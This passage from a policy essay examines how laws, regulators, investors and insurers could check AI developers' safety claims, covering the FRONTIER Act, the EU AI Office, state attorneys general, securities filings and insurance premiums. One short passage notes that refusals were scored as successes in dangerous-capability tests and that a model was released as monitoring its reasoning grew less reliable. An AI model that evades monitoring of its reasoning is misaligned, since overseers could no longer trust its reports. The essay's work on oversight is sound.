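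The bill defines adequate safeguards as those that make a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. Suppose a model brings $100 billion of benefits a year and has a 5% yearly chance of causing a $1 trillion catastrophe. The expected loss is $50 billion a year, so the model would pass, although many people would find a 5% chance intolerable. With the same risk but only $40 billion of benefits, it would fail. The verifier would need to estimate both the benefits and the risk, and neither has a market price. The verifier's conclusion would be an outside review unless the verifier also tried to break the safeguards.

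The bill's most useful provision for correcting outdated claims is a seven-day deadline. If new information or a change in the model leads a verifier to decide that its earlier favourable finding is no longer valid, it must tell the government and the developer within seven days. The developer then has seven days to explain its response, and the verifier has another seven to judge it. If the verifier finds an imminent catastrophic risk, it must refer the case within 72 hours to the Secretary of Commerce, who could suspend development, release or internal use of the model.

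For less urgent problems, the bill requires a developer to respond to recommendations but doesn't itself require the developer to follow them. Regulations could later specify when corrective action is mandatory.

Fathom, a group co-founded by Freedman that promotes independent verification, praises the bill for holding verifiers accountable. A verifier could lose its licence if models it had approved turned out to have inadequate safeguards, unless it had identified the problem and recommended an adequate fix. This would give verifiers a reason, which many outside testers lack today, to avoid false reassurance. It might also lead them to list every conceivable weakness to protect themselves. Because developers would choose among competing verifiers, a lenient one could still attract business. The government could order extra assessments to check a verifier's findings, which would make leniency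 riskier.

According to BillTrack50, the bill would also override state laws on risk transparency, auditing and incident reporting, while preserving consumer protection law. The state rules on false statements cover anything a developer says about catastrophic risk, whereas the federal rule would cover only statements in the developer's transparency reports that it knew were inaccurate. However, the federal definition of a reportable incident includes any loss of control, whether or not it causes an injury, so it would probably have covered the Hugging Face breach.

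### The European AI Office

Martino Lena (2026) explains in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices Behind Frontier Labs' Safety Claims* that, since 2 August 2026, Articles 91 to 93 of the AI Act have allowed the EU's AI Office to demand documents, run its own evaluations and request corrective measures, which can include withdrawing a model from the market. The Office can evaluate a model to settle doubts about compliance that remain after it has seen the documents, or to investigate a risk that could affect the whole EU. If its experts tried to break a safeguard and succeeded, they would mark the developer's claim to market, and the Office could act on the result.

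Developers can demonstrate compliance by following the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which is voluntary. Its safety chapter calls for qualified independent evaluators to test models that pose systemic risk, in addition to the developer's own testing. Independent testing isn't required if the model is at least as safe as one already assessed, or if the developer searched early but couldn't find a qualified evaluator. The developer first judges whether either exception applies, although the Office can question that judgment.

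Martino Lena objects that the Code leaves developers to decide which choices to disclose and how to describe them. She gives three examples:

- In tests of what GPT-6 Astra could do, OpenAI counted refusals as successes.
- OpenAI released Astra although monitoring its reasoning had become harder and less reliable.
- Anthropic didn't give the UK AI Security Institute access to Mythos 5.1 before its release, then committed itself to embedded evaluators a few days later.

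The way refusals are scored can change a result considerably. A model that completes 40 of 100 dangerous tasks, fails 30 and refuses 30 scores 70% if refusals count as successes and 40% if they count as failures. OpenAI took the cautious approach of counting them as successes, but another developer could make an identical model look much less capable by counting them as failures.

Martino Lena proposes a public taxonomy, maintained by the AI Office, of the choices behind developers' scores. Each developer would state what it chose at each step and why, and the Office could compare their answers. The taxonomy wouldn't require any particular choice, and some developers would probably give vague reasons. But a regulator could at least see when two scores weren't comparable.

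The table compares the five legal regimes.

| Law | Status | Did the developer follow its framework? | Is the safety claim true? | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | In force | Attorney general can sue | Only through the false-statement rule | $1 million per violation |
| New York RAISE Act | From January 2027 | Attorney general can sue | Only through the false-statement rule | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |
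| Illinois SB 315 | From January 2027, with audits from 2028 | Annual outside audit | False-statement rule, which the audit also covers | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |
| FRONTIER Act | Bill in committee as of September 2026 | Annual outside audit | Licensed verifier judges whether the safeguards are adequate | $1 million per violation per day |
| EU AI Act | Enforceable since August 2026 | AI Office can demand documents | AI Office can test the model | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

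A developer with $10 billion in turnover could face a European fine of $300 million, which is 300 times California's maximum for one violation. The FRONTIER Act's daily penalty would also reach $300 million after 300 days, so a developer would have a growing incentive to correct a false report quickly.

### Pledges and an industry standards body

Companies have also made promises outside these laws, such as the pledge in the White House Accord on Super Intelligence to work with independent auditors or evaluators. The Accord isn't a statute, so an attorney general can't seek a penalty under it.

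In July 2026 Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed an American-led standards body modelled on FINRA, the private organisation that regulates US brokers. *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026) reported that Anthropic, Google and OpenAI were discussing a body to test advanced models before release. OpenAI was also backing the FRONTIER Act.

FINRA can fine brokers or expel them, and expulsion matters because federal law requires most brokerage firms that deal with the public to belong. An AI body without similar legal backing could expel a developer, but the developer could keep selling its models. Such a body might still be useful for agreeing on common tests, which auditors in Illinois will need. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology told Rubio-Licht that outside testers can't change companies' behaviour without other measures,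 such as mandatory fixes when a model fails.

### State attorneys general and consumer law

State attorneys general can also challenge safety claims under general laws against deceptive business practices. These laws don't require a risk of mass casualties, so they can cover claims about everyday reliability.

In September 2024 the Texas attorney general settled such a case with Pieces Technologies, which sold hospitals an AI system for summarising patients' records. The company had advertised a "severe hallucination rate" of less than one in 100,000. The attorney general alleged that its figures were probably inaccurate and might have misled hospitals. Pieces denied wrongdoing and paid no penalty, and no court decided whether the figures were false.

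The settlement is still a useful template. If Pieces advertises such figures, it must either explain how it defines and calculates them or have an independent auditor substantiate them. By the 3/n rule, Pieces would have to check about 300,000 summaries and find no severe errors to support a rate of one in 100,000 at 95% confidence. An attorney general can demand the company's records to see whether it checked close to that many.

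A public pledge can become evidence in this kind of case. If a company advertised that independent evaluators checked its models and then stopped giving them access, the advertising might have misled customers. The state would need to prove that the statement was deceptive, because a complaint is only an allegation.

### Investors and securities filings

Anthropic has begun making securities filings as it prepares to go public, which exposes it to another kind of liability for its safety claims. A company that sells shares to the American public must register them. Buyers can sue if the registration misstates an important fact or omits one that investors need to avoid being misled. They don't have to prove that the company knew about the error or omission. The registration must be accurate when it takes effect, so the company has to amend a draft if new evidence contradicts it.

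Most risk ratings are opinions, which complicates such a suit. In *Omnicare* (2015), the US Supreme Court ruled that a sincere opinion isn't false merely because it turns out to be wrong. But an opinion can mislead if the company omits facts about its basis that conflict with what a reasonable investor would assume. Suppose a company wrote in a share registration that AI had not yet doubled its research speed, while its private central estimate was 1.97 times. Investors could argue that it should have disclosed how close the estimate was to doubling. Anthropic made a similar statement, but in a risk report rather than a share registration.

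Anthropic's November filing warned investors about its research threshold more clearly than its August report had warned the public. The company's forecast may have changed, but securities law also gives companies a reason to disclose risks early, because a warning helps their defense if shareholders sue after the shares fall.

Investors' claims can be far larger than the penalties in state AI laws. If a company sold $20 billion of shares and they fell 10% when the truth came out, buyers could claim up to $2 billion, less any part of the fall that the company proved had another cause. However, investors can recover only their own losses, and a false claim about a danger to the public might never affect the share price. Most large shareholder suits also end in dismissal or settlement, so they seldom produce a finding on whether the company's statement was false.

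### Insurers' premiums and exclusions

An insurance premium comes closest to a market price for an AI developer's risk, because the insurer loses money if it underestimates the danger. Suppose an insurer charges $20 million a year to cover a single loss of $500 million, and sets aside 40% of the premium for costs and profit. That leaves $12 million for claims, which implies that the insurer puts the yearly chance of the loss at 2.4%. A developer that had published an estimate of 0.1% would need to explain why the insurer's estimate was 24 times higher.

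Insurers currently have little evidence on which to base such a price. Freedman and Hadfield argue that a market for catastrophic AI risk is hard to build without trusted outside assessments, and they expect licensed verifiers to help. Both have an interest in that conclusion, but insurers generally need independent evidence about rare events. A high premium could also reflect the insurer's ignorance more than the developer's risk.

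Some insurers may decline to price the risk. Since January 2026, Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for American insurers, has offered optional clauses that exclude harm from generative AI. An exclusion leaves the developer to pay for that harm with its own money, but it doesn't show that a model is dangerous, just as an asset without buyers isn't necessarily worthless.

Where cover is available, insurers can ask for updated evidence at each renewal and charge more if it has worsened. They can often cancel a policy if the developer misstated important facts in its application. These powers could force a developer to revise outdated claims every year, even if no regulator or court has acted.

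But a premium reflects only what the insurer might have to pay. If a catastrophe caused $50 billion of damage and the policy paid at most $500 million, the premium would account for 1% of the harm. A developer that couldn't pay for the rest could buy the full $500 million of coverage at a modest price and still leave the public with most of the risk.
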